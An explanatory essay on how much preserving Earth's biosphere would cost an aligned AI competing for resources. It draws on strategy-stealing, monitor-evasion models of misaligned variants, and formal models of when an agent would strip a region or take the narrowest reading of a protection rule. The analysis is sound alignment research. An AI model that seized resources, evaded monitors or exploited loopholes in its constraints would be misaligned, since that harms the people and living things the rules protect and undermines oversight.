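# What it costs an aligned AI to preserve Earth's biosphere while it accumulates resources

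## Why needing a particular place can put an accumulator at a disadvantage

Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more energy, raw materials, computing hardware and money. Capable AI systems with very different goals might therefore behave alike for a long time, gathering resources first and spending them later. This applies both to an aligned AI, which tries to do what the people it works for want, and to an unaligned AI, which pursues some other goal. If the two compete, the resources each has gathered by the end will largely determine whose goals shape the future.

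Most people want to go on living on Earth, and many also want its forests, seas and other species to last. For these goals, the biosphere (everything alive on Earth, with the air, water and soil it lives in) is a *specific asset*: a particular thing that must survive for a goal to be met and that other resources, such as energy and hardware, cannot fully replace. An AI that gathers resources for people who want the biosphere to last is a *careful accumulator*, because it must keep the asset intact while it expands. An *indifferent accumulator* gives the asset no weight. It may have no ill will toward living things, but it will build on a wetland or heat a river whenever that is the most efficient way to grow.

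The careful accumulator therefore has fewer options than its rival. It is less clear how much this matters, and there is a serious argument that it should hardly matter at all.

### The argument that good goals cost almost nothing

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). In his example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans hope that, on average across possible outcomes, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving ends that humans like. Starting with 99% does not guarantee this, because the AI's 1% might grow faster. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a short essay on Christiano's argument, illustrates this with two funds. If one triples every year and the other only doubles, the first will eventually hold nearly all the wealth.

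Humans also seem to start at a disadvantage because they have not yet worked out what they want in the long run, while an unaligned AI already has definite goals. Christiano proposes that humans collect *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power whose use they can decide later. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains them similar flexible influence. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money by trading, an aligned AI can trade in the same way and earn the profits for humans.

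The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and doesn't imply that the aligned AI has to spy on the unaligned one. Christiano explains in the comments under his post that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its plan. Even if the aligned AI understood nothing about its user's wishes, it could fall back on a plan that serves a wide variety of long-term goals. This is *goal-neutral accumulation*, which means gathering resources in the way that would be best whatever the final goal turned out to be.

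To argue that 99% stays 99%, Christiano relies on a theorem of Jessica Taylor's. In Taylor's game, every player picks an action and then receives a share of a prize. The game is *unit-sum*, meaning that no share is negative and the shares always add up to one. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that the players do not know. The game is also symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everybody does but not on who the player is. Taylor proved that in such a game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can respond to the other side's strategy so that it expects at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

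The proof works as follows for k = 100 players, one of which is the unaligned AI. Each of the other 99 plays as the AI does, and if the AI picks its action at random, each of them makes a separate random draw with the same odds. Nothing then distinguishes the AI from the others, so all 100 have the same expected share. The shares add up to one, so each player's expected share is 1/100, and the other 99 together have an expected share of 99/100.

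The theorem applies to the world only if several conditions hold. The prize must have a fixed size, so that fighting over it cannot shrink it. Every player must have the same actions available, and each action must bring the same return whoever takes it. The majority must know how the minority plays. Taylor noticed that a real plan for gathering resources also depends on the player's situation. A player would therefore have to copy a rival's method for turning a situation into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer that method. Having a majority is also not always enough. The theorem guarantees only one half to a coalition of three players out of five, because three players cannot be divided into whole copies of a two-player rival.

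In the forum exchange *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, one participant defends the fixed-size condition. They argue that once people have more or less completely solved alignment, those who care mostly about long-run resources face a nearly unit-sum contest, with few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a conjectured physical catastrophe that would destroy everything it reached. This may well be right about those people, but someone who wants the Amazon to survive also cares about something besides long-run resources.

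### Where a specific asset breaks the symmetry

Suppose the quickest way to expand is to cover the continents with solar panels and data centres, and to let their heat ruin the climate for whatever lives there. An indifferent accumulator does this. The 99 human groups could physically do it too, but each would lose what it most wanted its new machinery to protect. In Taylor's game, either this action is missing from the humans' list, or it is on the list and the shares no longer measure what the humans care about. The proof fails on either description, because it assumes that the majority plays as the minority does and is equally well served by the result.

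*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* makes the same point about "power". The death of all humans might increase an AI's power but would not increase humanity's, so what counts as a gain depends on one's values. As a fix, the essay suggests copying at a finer grain: humans might adopt the patterns of thought the AI uses to find a clever plan, rather than the plan itself.

That repair helps if the rival thinks of better plans. But a careful accumulator has to reject a destructive plan even if it thinks of one. If two planners are equally good but one must keep the biosphere intact, that one has fewer plans to choose from. Its best plan for gathering resources can therefore match the other's but never beat it.

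This establishes the direction of the gap but not its size. If the fastest plan leaves the biosphere alone, because sunlight is steadier and ore is easier to get elsewhere, the gap is zero and the strategy-stealing assumption is unaffected. If the fastest plan would damage the biosphere, the gap could be large. Its size therefore depends largely on facts about energy, heat and distance, which can't be derived from game theory.

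The opposite mistake is to copy the rival too closely. In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai imagines an unaligned AI that uses up things useful for human goals to get things useful for its own. The aligned AI does the same, and by the time humans have figured out their goals, it is too late. He immediately set the worry aside because goal-neutral accumulation was only an interim measure, and humans would move on from it before reaching most of the universe's resources, say within a thousand years. That seems a fair answer for distant galaxies, but it is a weak one for the biosphere, which industry can reach from the first day and could destroy well before the thousand years are up.

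### How serious Christiano and Carlsmith take the problem to be

Christiano does not claim that the assumption holds exactly. He lists eleven ways it could fail, two of which involve a specific asset.

The fourth is human fragility. An aligned AI may have to keep humans alive, because they would like to live and because they may need time and space to work out what they want and tell the AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal) doesn't have this burden, and could gain an advantage by threatening the ecosystems people rely on. Christiano adds that the paperclip AI may instead be the more vulnerable one, since values that reside in machines also depend on complex infrastructure. But he sees a lasting problem in that "do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only if the human is there to consult. On this account, the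 biosphere matters because it keeps alive the people whose wishes the AI is supposed to carry out, even if nobody values other species for their own sake.

Christiano's eleventh failure is broader, because people care about much besides their influence over the long-term future. If the unaligned AI devotes all of its 1% of resources to long-run influence and the humans devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI makes about 9% of the total investment, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage. The humans invest less at the start, but nothing in the example makes their investment grow more slowly afterwards, and a majority might recover even the initial loss, for instance by taxing savers.

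A duty to protect a place does not fit neatly into this picture. Christiano distinguishes preferences about *how* one acquires resources, and grants that an agent without such scruples could gain an advantage. He thinks these preferences, if strong, probably violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. A rule against wrecking the biosphere looks like a preference of this kind, since it applies to every mine and power station built on Earth.

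Still, he mostly expects such complications to be small, because people's short-term preferences should be largely compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources. He adds, "But I'm not confident about that," and this doubt matters because he gives no calculation to support the estimate. Overall, he concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to true to act on. Part of his reason is that a large human majority, unlike Taylor's players, can stop a minority from doing something bad instead of having to match it.

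Wei Dai objected to treating "one-time" as reassuring, writing that even an advantage that occurs only once could deprive humans of much of the potential value of the universe. He was arguing about people who give the long term too little weight, but the point applies here too. A one-time loss will not repeat, but it could be a thousandth of everything or nine tenths of it.

Six years after Christiano's post, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the subject in a talk, *Can goodness compete?* (July 2025). He sets aside the extra resources needed to get an AI to pursue the intended goal, and asks whether some goals would still do worse in competition because of their content. He suggests distinguishing the labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard, the parent supplies the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the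 children are what the parent values. AI might make the labour as competitive as anyone's, but the children would still need guarding.

Among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail, Carlsmith lists "unique vulnerabilities", and his one example is that agents with good values may specifically have to protect frail biological humans. He spends one sentence on this and doesn't estimate the size of the problem. Agents that value consumption for its own sake worry him far more. The talk therefore shows that the problem was still on the list in 2025, but it is little evidence that the problem is big. The talk does add a contrast with races that leave everybody worse off. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to negotiate. A rival that has no use for living things loses nothing if the biosphere is destroyed, and it gains if its competitor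 is the only one trying to save it. Any agreement to spare the Earth would have to give that rival some other reason to sign.

### Set-aside, growth and exposure

Protecting an asset can set a careful accumulator back in ways that behave very differently over time, so "one-time" and "not a big deal" are too coarse to judge the disadvantage by. The toy calculations below all start with Christiano's 99 units for the careful side and 1 for the indifferent side.

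The *set-aside cost* is the one-off loss from leaving part of the resource base unused. Suppose the careful side starts with 99 units to its rival's 1, permanently leaves 1% of its holdings alone, and otherwise grows as fast as the rival. It then has 98.01 working units against 1, so its share of the working total falls from 99% to 98.99%. If it left half of its holdings alone, its share would still be 98%. Neither share falls further over time, because both sides' working resources grow at the same rate.

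The *growth cost* is the loss from expanding more slowly, or later, than a rival. It compounds until expansion ends, so a slight drag on growth can be trivial or ruinous depending on how long expansion lasts. If the careful side starts with 99% of resources and doubles them every year, while a rival starts with 1% and triples them, the rival overtakes it in the twelfth year. If the rival instead grows at 10% a year and the careful side at 9%, overtaking takes about 500 years, and if expansion stops after ten years the careful side still holds 98.9%. A late start does similar damage. If holdings double every year, each year of waiting halves what the late starter would otherwise have had.

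*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this disadvantage formally. In the model, AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share x of its resources, and a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if and only if σq is less than x, that is, if the expected penalty is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up. In a hypothetical case where aligned variants leave humans 5%, monitors who catch half the misaligned variants and take 8% of each one's resources impose an expected penalty of 4%, so misaligned variants spread. If the monitors take 20% instead, the expected penalty is 10% and misaligned variants die out.

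Christiano's remark that a majority can simply stop a minority therefore holds only if being stopped sets the minority back at least as much as restraint sets back everyone else. Mohseni's result assumes, though, that aligned variants give up the same *fraction* however large they become. A planet has a fixed size, so for an accumulator that has grown far beyond it, one planet left alone is a shrinking fraction of the whole, and the loss looks more like a one-time set-aside. If every new factory must make room for the biosphere, the loss recurs with each round of building, and Mohseni's condition applies fully.

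The *exposure cost* is whatever the careful accumulator loses to threats against the asset or spends on defending it. It can arise even where protection takes up no useful land and slows nothing down, because the asset is in a known place and its owner would make concessions to keep it. A single concession is a one-off loss, but a permanent defence budget also slows growth because it diverts resources from investment every year.

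How much the difference between the two accumulators matters depends on how large each of these losses is and when it occurs. Timing matters most for lost growth. During the *transition*, the period in which AI takes over most production while industry is still mostly on Earth, factories take up land that forests need and release heat that forests can tolerate only up to a limit. A careful accumulator may therefore have to limit its growth just when its rival is growing fastest.

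## Deciding what has to be preserved

How much an AI must limit its accumulation of resources depends on exactly what it has to preserve. "Preserve life on Earth" could require as little as maintaining a freezer full of embryos or as much as building nothing anywhere. The table lists five possible requirements, from loosest to strictest.

| What must survive | What the accumulator may still do | What it may not do |
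|---|---|---|
| Stored humans or records, such as frozen embryos, genomes or (if it ever becomes possible) scanned brains | Use the whole surface of the planet | Lose or erase the store |
| Living humans in enclosed habitats | Strip or overheat everything outside the walls | Cut off the habitats' power, air, food or room |
| A habitable Earth surface | Replace forests with farms, cities and solar panels, and let most wild species die out | Make the air, water or temperature outdoors unfit for people |
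| A functioning biosphere | Build on some land and disturb some habitats | Clear so much land, or warm the planet so far, that species and natural cycles collapse |
| Particular places unaltered, within a functioning biosphere | Build elsewhere, if the effects do not reach those places | Mine, clear or redesign them, even with a promise to put them back |

People may want something preserved because it is useful or because they care about it for its own sake. If they want it only for its usefulness, a good enough substitute can replace it.

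One of Christiano's reasons for keeping humans alive was that they could work out their goals and tell the AI. If this were the only reason, frozen embryos would not be enough, since nobody can consult them. People in enclosed habitats could work out their goals if they had room to live, freedom to argue and no reason to fear the AI that ran their air supply. The AI would not need to preserve any wildlife for this purpose.

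Enclosed habitats would have to replace the services that the biosphere now provides, which is hard. In 1991 eight people began a two-year stay in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. Microbes in its soil used up so much oxygen that the operators eventually had to pump more in. A much more capable engineer could presumably do better, and human survival would then not require protecting anything outside the walls.

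### How far machines can stand in for nature

Environmental economists have long argued about this kind of replacement. They often describe nature as *natural capital*, a stock that yields useful goods and services much as a factory does. *Life Beyond Capital*, published by the British research centre CUSP, sets out the usual positions. *Weak sustainability* requires only that the total stock of natural and human-made capital does not shrink. *Strong sustainability* adds that some critical level of natural capital must remain, because human-made capital cannot replace it. In *Weak versus strong sustainability*, Neumayer (2025) says the central question in the debate is whether such replacement is possible.

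A toy calculation shows how much depends on the answer. A society has 100 units of nature and 100 units of machinery, which give it a welfare of 100. It then loses some nature and builds enough machinery to bring welfare back to 100. If the two are perfect substitutes, welfare is their ordinary average. If they are moderate substitutes, it is their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If they are poor substitutes, it is their harmonic mean, which is always less than twice the smaller number.

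| Nature left | Machinery needed if substitution is perfect | If it is middling | If it is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 111 | 113 |
| 60 | 140 | 167 | 300 |
| 51 | 149 | 196 | 2,550 |
| 50 | 150 | 200 | No amount is enough |

When 90 units of nature remain, the three assumptions imply almost the same amount of machinery. A society that has used up little nature therefore learns very little about which assumption is true, and by the time the difference is obvious, the society may be close to the point where no amount of machinery helps. Neumayer's chapter *Resources, the environment, and economic growth* concludes that the dispute depends on beliefs about future substitution and technical progress that nobody can falsify.

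Even so, there is a case for starting cautiously, by counting nature separately. *A Framework for the practical application of the concepts of critical natural capital* (Ekins, Simon and colleagues, 2003) points out that someone who does this can discover that machinery can replace a particular part of nature, and then relax the rule. Someone who converts everything into one sum of money has already assumed that such replacement works, and can't find the exceptions by looking at the total. Mistakes about nature are also harder to reverse, because people can't bring back a species the way they can rebuild a factory they still know how to build. Caution is a disadvantage when a rival is expanding without it, but that is a reason to settle quickly which parts of nature are replaceable, not to assume that all of them are.

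Ekins and colleagues define *critical natural capital* as natural capital that performs important environmental functions that manufactured capital cannot. Nature supplies raw materials, absorbs waste, keeps the planet fit for life (through a stable climate and the ozone layer, for example) and provides beauty that people enjoy. These functions all depend on processes inside ecosystems that people seldom notice, such as nutrient cycling. Someone who wants only a habitable surface may therefore have to protect much of a functioning biosphere, at least until machines can perform those functions.

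The protection could be temporary. Ekins and colleagues call wholesale substitution improbable "with current knowledge and technologies", and advanced AI might change both. They also argue that manufactured capital can never fully replace natural capital because making it requires natural capital. Manufacturing does require ore and energy, but an accumulator can get those from lifeless rock and sunlight. Today even a person who cares only about output has some reason to protect soils and fisheries, because people have to eat. An economy of machines would need much less from living things, so the case for keeping the biosphere would increasingly depend on people valuing it for itself.

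### Whether a restored or simulated biosphere counts

An AI might offer to use the Earth's surface now and rebuild it later. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AI systems, argues that preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying and then resurrecting it. Chakrabarti adds that resurrected humans would be much less inclined to trust the AI, and that an AI that goes ahead anyway should at least make sure it has the technical ability to restore the Earth. These warnings are sensible, but they would lose most of their force if restoration became reliable and took few resources.

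The philosopher Robert Elliot argued in 1982 that something would be lost even then. *“Faking nature” revisited* ranks his essay among the strongest philosophical rejections of the basis of restoration ecology, the practice of repairing damaged ecosystems. *Faking Nature* begins with a mining company that wants to dig up coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to rebuild them afterwards. The *restoration thesis* is the claim that re-creating the dunes later makes up for destroying them. Elliot assumes, for the sake of argument, that the company could make a copy nobody could tell from the original. He still rejects the thesis, because part of a natural area's value lies in how it came to be, which the company cannot reproduce.

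He supports this with imagined cases. In one, a council wants to lay sewer pipes where a fragile sculpture stands, and offers the owner a replica that would fool the best experts. The owner might prefer the replica to nothing but would hardly accept it as full compensation. In another, someone promised a Vermeer is disappointed to receive an exact replica of one that was destroyed.

Elliot's example closest to a world run by advanced AI concerns John, who loves wilderness. First, a technologist wires him to a machine that gives him the experience of a hike. Later he walks through a plastic forest, and then through real trees planted on an old strip mine. Each time he believes he is in the wild. Elliot ranks the plastic forest slightly above the machine, and the replanted forest far above the plastic one. But John fails to get what he wants every time, because he wants the wilderness to exist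 and not only to feel as if it did. On this ranking, a simulated biosphere would be worth very little and a restored one a great deal, though still less than the original.

Elliot's position restricts an accumulator less than it may seem to. He values a place's unbroken causal continuity with its past, and declaring the place a national park does not break that continuity. An AI could therefore guard a forest without turning it into an artefact. Naturalness also comes in degrees. Most farmland has little of it, so an accumulator that held Elliot's view would build on fields before it cleared old forest. He adds that other considerations may outweigh the loss of a natural place.

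*"Faking Nature": A Review* objects that faking is a kind of deception, while someone can restore a landscape without deceiving anyone. This is an objection to the title "Faking Nature" more than to the argument, because the owner of the sculpture knows that the replacement is a replica and still loses something.

The review's other, more serious objection is that the fact that some people value untouched areas more does not prove that those areas are more valuable. This matters less for an aligned AI than it does in ethics, because the AI is trying to do what people want. If people want the original dunes, the AI has a reason to keep them, whether or not a philosopher could show that their preference is correct. But Elliot's cases cannot show how many people have this preference or what they would give up for it.

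### Valuing what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a broader preference, covering statues and old colleges as well as forests, for keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something of greater value (*Rescuing conservatism*, 2011). His main reason is that one can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for the value it contains. Someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats it, in Cohen's words, as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, 2021). Cohen also argues that a thing may have a special relation to a person, and that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything.

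The preference has limits. Bader (2013) expresses them as a formula in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that includes Cohen's essay. Replacement is justified only if y − x > Δ(x), where x is the value of the existing thing, y is the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x gets because the thing already exists.

If a forest has a value of 100 and Cohen's preference gives it extra weight equal to a fifth of its value, a replacement must be worth more than 120 to justify losing the forest. A replacement worth 115 falls short, but one worth 130 is enough. Cohen's preference alone would therefore not save the biosphere from an AI accumulating resources that could turn it into something worth many times more. A requirement to preserve the biosphere whatever the replacement is worth needs a stronger basis.

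Bader also shows that the formula can lock in a mistake. Suppose an AI wrongly replaces the forest with the version worth 115. That version now exists, so it gets its own extra weight of 23. Upgrading to the version worth 130 would gain only 15, so the rule now forbids it, even though that version was the right choice at the start.

Nebel finds a similar problem with restoration. If somebody ruins an old college and could still undo the changes, Cohen's principle gives a reason to preserve the ruined version and none to bring back the old one. Likewise, if an AI hastily replaced the biosphere, the principle could protect the replacement. The principle is therefore safer as a reason not to replace things than as a guide to what to do once they have been replaced.

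Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about what supports it, and an AI would protect different parts of the Earth depending on which answer it accepted. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to things in their lives and that breaking these attachments is painful. An AI that relied on this alone would protect well-loved places but might clear seabed that nobody had ever seen.

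Nebel thinks people have reason to preserve unvisited wilderness too. On his account, if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, people should preserve it when survival is good for that thing. He also thinks bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for the ecosystem. This would cover the seabed, but only if something without feelings can be better or worse off, and Nebel accepts that reasonable people disagree about that.

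Much the same conclusion may also follow without any special preference for existing things. Sass (2021) observes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge acts by their results can count historical significance as valuable in itself. *Irreplaceable Value* argues that things such as the Mona Lisa are irreplaceable because they have valuable properties that nothing else could have. The biosphere's history is a good candidate for such a property, because an AI could design richer forests but couldn't give them billions of years of unbroken descent.

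### Welfare, patterns and the suffering of wild animals

For people who think that only welfare matters, a forest's history has no value of its own. They care about how life goes for the animals in the forest and for anyone it affects, so a simulation that produced as much happiness would be just as good. Elliot concedes that classical utilitarians, who aim to maximise happiness, will oppose a restoration project only if it produces less happiness. The answer changes if welfare means people getting what they want. John wanted a real forest, so a fake one leaves him worse off even if he never finds out.

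Another reply is that the value of a species or an ecosystem lies in its pattern, which includes genes, behaviour and the ways living things depend on one another, so a copy that reproduces all of this loses nothing important. Even on this view, destroying the original early would be a mistake, because nobody has a complete record to copy from. Biologists have not yet described most species, and a genome does not contain what a young whale learns from its mother. The AI would have to preserve the original until the record was complete, and only then could it save resources by storing the record instead.

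Advocates of wild-animal welfare doubt that intact nature is good for the animals that live in it. Many species produce far more young than can survive. As a toy example, suppose a pair of fish lays 2,000 eggs and the population is stable, so on average two of the young live to breed. If 200 live long enough to feel anything, 198 of those die before breeding. If each of these short lives contains more suffering than pleasure, the two adult lives would each have to be 99 times as good as a short life is bad to offset them.

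Each step in this estimate is uncertain. Nobody knows whether newly hatched fish can suffer, or how much experience a brief life contains, and different guesses could reverse the result. The estimate is therefore a poor reason to destroy something nobody could restore. But it does show that a benevolent person need not want nature left alone. Someone who accepts the estimate might want a functioning biosphere with fewer painful deaths, and a rule against altering particular places would forbid the necessary changes there.

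Cohen's principle doesn't settle the matter either. Bader asks whether, if there is extra reason to protect existing good things, there is also extra reason to destroy existing bad things. He complains that Cohen never addresses this.

### Requirements that are too loose or too broad

A requirement is too loose if an AI can meet it while losing most of what people wanted to keep. For example, an AI could satisfy "keep humans alive" by housing people in enclosed habitats. Chakrabarti begins the letter by asking future AIs not to endanger "the ecological conditions on Earth that allow humanity to survive". Taken literally, this protects breathable air and farmland but not elephants, although Chakrabarti later asks the AI to spare the whole biosphere. An aligned AI with enough time would ask what people meant, but one in a race has a reason to prefer the narrowest reading, which leaves it the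 most to build with. Any extinctions that follow will probably be permanent.

At the other extreme, a rule may forbid almost everything. Ekins and colleagues mention a version of sustainability that would conserve all natural capital, so no mine could open. The economist Herman Daly dismissed this version as "absurdly strong".

The same mistake can be made beyond the Earth. Nebel thinks people have some reason to preserve distant planets, even if destroying them would make way for more beautiful ones. By Elliot's measure, Mercury is more natural than nearly all of Europe, because humans have hardly touched it. But Elliot accepts that it may be good to turn an utterly barren landscape into something richer, and he never claims that everything natural has value. A rule that protected every natural object would put asteroids and lifeless planets off limits, leaving an AI that accumulates resources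 with no alternative site to the Earth.

Ekins and colleagues suggest a more manageable procedure. They identify the functions that matter, set a standard for each, and measure the *sustainability gap*, the distance between that standard and the present state. For the biosphere, standards might cover temperature, water, the area of each main habitat and the survival of species. A list of particular places could protect what people value for its history, which no general standard would capture. Under such a requirement, an AI could build a data centre on an old industrial site but not in a listed forest, even if it promised to replant every tree.

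## How strongly an AI's goals must protect the asset

A list of protected forests and temperature limits is useful only if the AI's goals give it enough reason to respect the list when breaking it would advance its other goals. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a simple mathematical model that helps show how much reason is enough. They wanted to formalize an older argument that an AI with almost any goal will gather resources, and to find out when such an AI would leave part of the universe alone.

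### A model of an agent that gathers resources

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, such as "forest" or "cleared". The agent chooses an action aᵢ for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state.

Many actions need resources. The agent holds a pool of them and divides some or all of the pool among the regions. In each region, it can take only the actions that the region's share allows, though it can always do nothing. An action may use resources up or yield new ones, and whatever the agent does not allocate stays in the pool. Anything that makes further actions possible counts as a resource, including technology. A rocket, for example, could allow actions on Mars.

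The agent's goal is a *utility function*, a rule that gives every state a number. That number is the sum of the utilities of the regions, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ). Only the final state counts, so the agent picks a strategy that leads to a final state with the highest utility it can achieve.

A *null action* yields no new resources, as when the agent watches a forest instead of felling it for timber. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in and yields something new along the way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later return that energy. The agent is *indifferent* to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in.

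### When the agent must interfere

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. If some optimal strategy leaves enough resources spare for a cheap lunch there, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in the region. Taking the cheap lunch cannot lower the agent's total utility, because it uses nothing the agent needs elsewhere and the state of the region does not affect that utility. The theorem shows only that the agent *may* interfere, since a strategy that leaves the region alone might do equally well.

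Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an indifferent agent must act in region i. Let u be the highest utility the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking anything from region i. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a strategy b in the other regions, and U(b) > u, then every optimal strategy for the agent includes a non-null action in region i.

For a careful accumulator, which is not indifferent to the biosphere, the relevant result is Theorem 3. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the best and worst states of region i by the agent's own scoring. Under the same conditions as before, every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region i if

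U(b) > u + Δuᵢ.

In a toy example, an agent can get a value of 100 from other regions without touching the Earth, and it values the Earth's state at between 0 and 5. If it leaves the Earth alone, its total is at most 105. If the Earth's resources would add 8 elsewhere, the agent will take them, because its total would then be at least 108 even if the Earth's state fell to 0. If they would add only 3, taking them and ruining the Earth would give 103, which is less than 105, so the theorem no longer implies that the agent will interfere.

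The agent might still damage the Earth. Suppose it could get the extra 3 by damaging the Earth only partly, so that the Earth's value falls from 5 to 3. The total would then be 103 + 3 = 106, which beats 105. A weight that exceeds the whole gain from the Earth's resources therefore rules out destroying the Earth completely, but not smaller trades in each of which the agent gains more than it loses.

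The theorem, however, establishes less than the word "interfere" suggests. A non-null action is any action that yields something new, so cutting down a single tree counts as interference. The theorem does not imply that the agent cuts down the rest. How many more it cuts down depends on how much value each further tree adds elsewhere and how much value its loss subtracts where it stood.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use these results to argue that a powerful AI would not ignore the Earth just because space has much more matter and energy. An agent indifferent to the Earth can take both the asteroids and the Earth. It would leave the Earth alone only if the Earth's resources were not worth the effort of taking them.

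### Why valuing a region is different from leaving it alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy example called the *Bit Universe*. Each region is a row of m bits, each 0, 1 or X. At each step, the agent may burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The agent's utility is the number of 1s, with those in region i multiplied by a weight wᵢ.

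First suppose that region h has zero weight. As long as the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one. Any strategy that leaves two bits in h unburned can be improved. If a 0 remains in some region that counts, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no such 0 remains, the agent must have burned at least one useful bit to get enough energy, and it would have done better to burn a bit in h instead.

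Suppose h has a positive weight. The agent still changes or burns every 0 in the region except at most one. If two 0s were left, it could raise its total by burning one and using the energy to turn the other into a 1. The agent may also burn some of the 1s if it can use the energy in a region with a higher weight.

For example, take a region whose eight bits read 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, and whose residents like it as it is. An agent that values the region and has no other source of energy burns two of the 0s and turns the other two into 1s. If it has energy to spare, it turns all four into 1s. Half of the pattern is lost in both cases, and raising the region's weight would not prevent this. An AI that valued a landscape by how much living wood it has would have a similar reason to plant trees on every bog and meadow.

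This failure comes from counting 1s, not from using a utility function. In a variant of the toy model, the agent could get w points for every bit in the region that still has its original value. It would then lose w points for each bit it burned and gain one unit of energy, which it could use to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If a 1 elsewhere is worth 3 points, the agent leaves the region alone when w is 4 and burns it when w is 2. Protection therefore needs both a correct description of what should survive and a large enough weight, and a mistake in either can make it fail.

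### How much the model leaves out

The model has only one agent that competes for resources, but competition can make the Earth's resources much more valuable. As a toy example, suppose that taking them would normally gain the agent 3 elsewhere, but any useful extraction would ruin the Earth's state, which the agent values at 5. The agent therefore leaves them alone. Now suppose a rival appears, and the winner of their contest will get everything outside the Earth, worth 100. If the Earth's resources would raise the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, they are now worth 10, so the agent takes them even though it still values the Earth's state at 5.

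Scoring only the final state creates a different problem. An agent that can restore a region before the last step is not penalized for stripping it in the meantime, even if people and animals have to live through the damage. Someone who shares Elliot's view that a restored dune is worth less than the original would want the region's state to include a record of what had happened to it. The mathematics allows such a record, but whoever writes the goal has to think to include it.

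In the model, the regions affect one another only through the resources they supply to the agent. A real power station can warm a river without taking anything from it, so even an AI that extracts nothing from a forest could destroy it through what it builds nearby.

No real system optimizes perfectly, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. A weaker agent might never find the profitable plan. It might also wreck a region that its goal protects by misjudging how much damage the region can take. The theorems describe what an agent has reason to do. A protection that works only because the agent is too weak to get around it will fail as the agent improves.

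Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that such specific rules about regions and resources give only limited support to the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking. He also argues that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing its goal. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a student's summary, similarly objects that a toy model cannot prove something about the world, but expects the result to hold in many other toy models. Both criticisms of the general claim are fair, but they are weaker objections here because the goals are known and the resources clearly help to achieve them.

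### A weight in the goal

The simplest way to protect the biosphere is to give its survival a weight in the AI's goal, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares do with regions. The AI can then compare small harms with large benefits and, for example, build a hospital on a meadow. But with any finite weight, a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh the loss of the biosphere, as Theorem 3 shows.

An aligned AI should give up a forest if people would really make that trade for what the AI could get in exchange. But nobody knows how much gain would justify the loss, and the possible gain would grow enormously as an AI expanded across a galaxy, while the biosphere stayed the size of a planet.

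Whether an AI preserves the Earth depends heavily on how it values additional resources. Suppose again that preserving the Earth is worth 5 points to the AI, and that using it up would raise the AI's other holdings from 1,000 units to 1,100. If each unit is worth one point, the AI gains 100 points by using up the Earth, so it does. If each *doubling* is worth one point instead, it would gain only about 0.14 points, so it preserves the Earth. But an AI that has only 10 units elsewhere, and could reach 1,000 by using up the Earth, would gain about 6.6 points even under the second rule, so it would use up the Earth. In this toy calculation, diminishing returns protect the Earth better from a rich AI than from a poor one.

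### A hard constraint

A *hard constraint* rules out some plans, no matter how much the AI would gain from them. For example, an AI could be limited to plans that keep every listed habitat above a minimum area. Theorem 3 does not apply to hard constraints in the same way, because the gain from breaking them no longer matters.

The constraint still has to set the right limit. An AI that profits from clearing land has a reason to clear up to that limit. If the constraint allows it to clear 30% of a forest and the forest collapses once 25% is cleared, the AI will destroy the forest while obeying the constraint. A weight at least gives it a reason to stop earlier if it predicts the collapse.

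A rule that allowed no risk would forbid almost every action, because almost every action has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Suppose the rule permits any action with at most a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the biosphere. An AI that took a million actions at that limit, with independent risks, would have about a 63% chance of destroying it. The limit must therefore apply to the total risk over the whole period.

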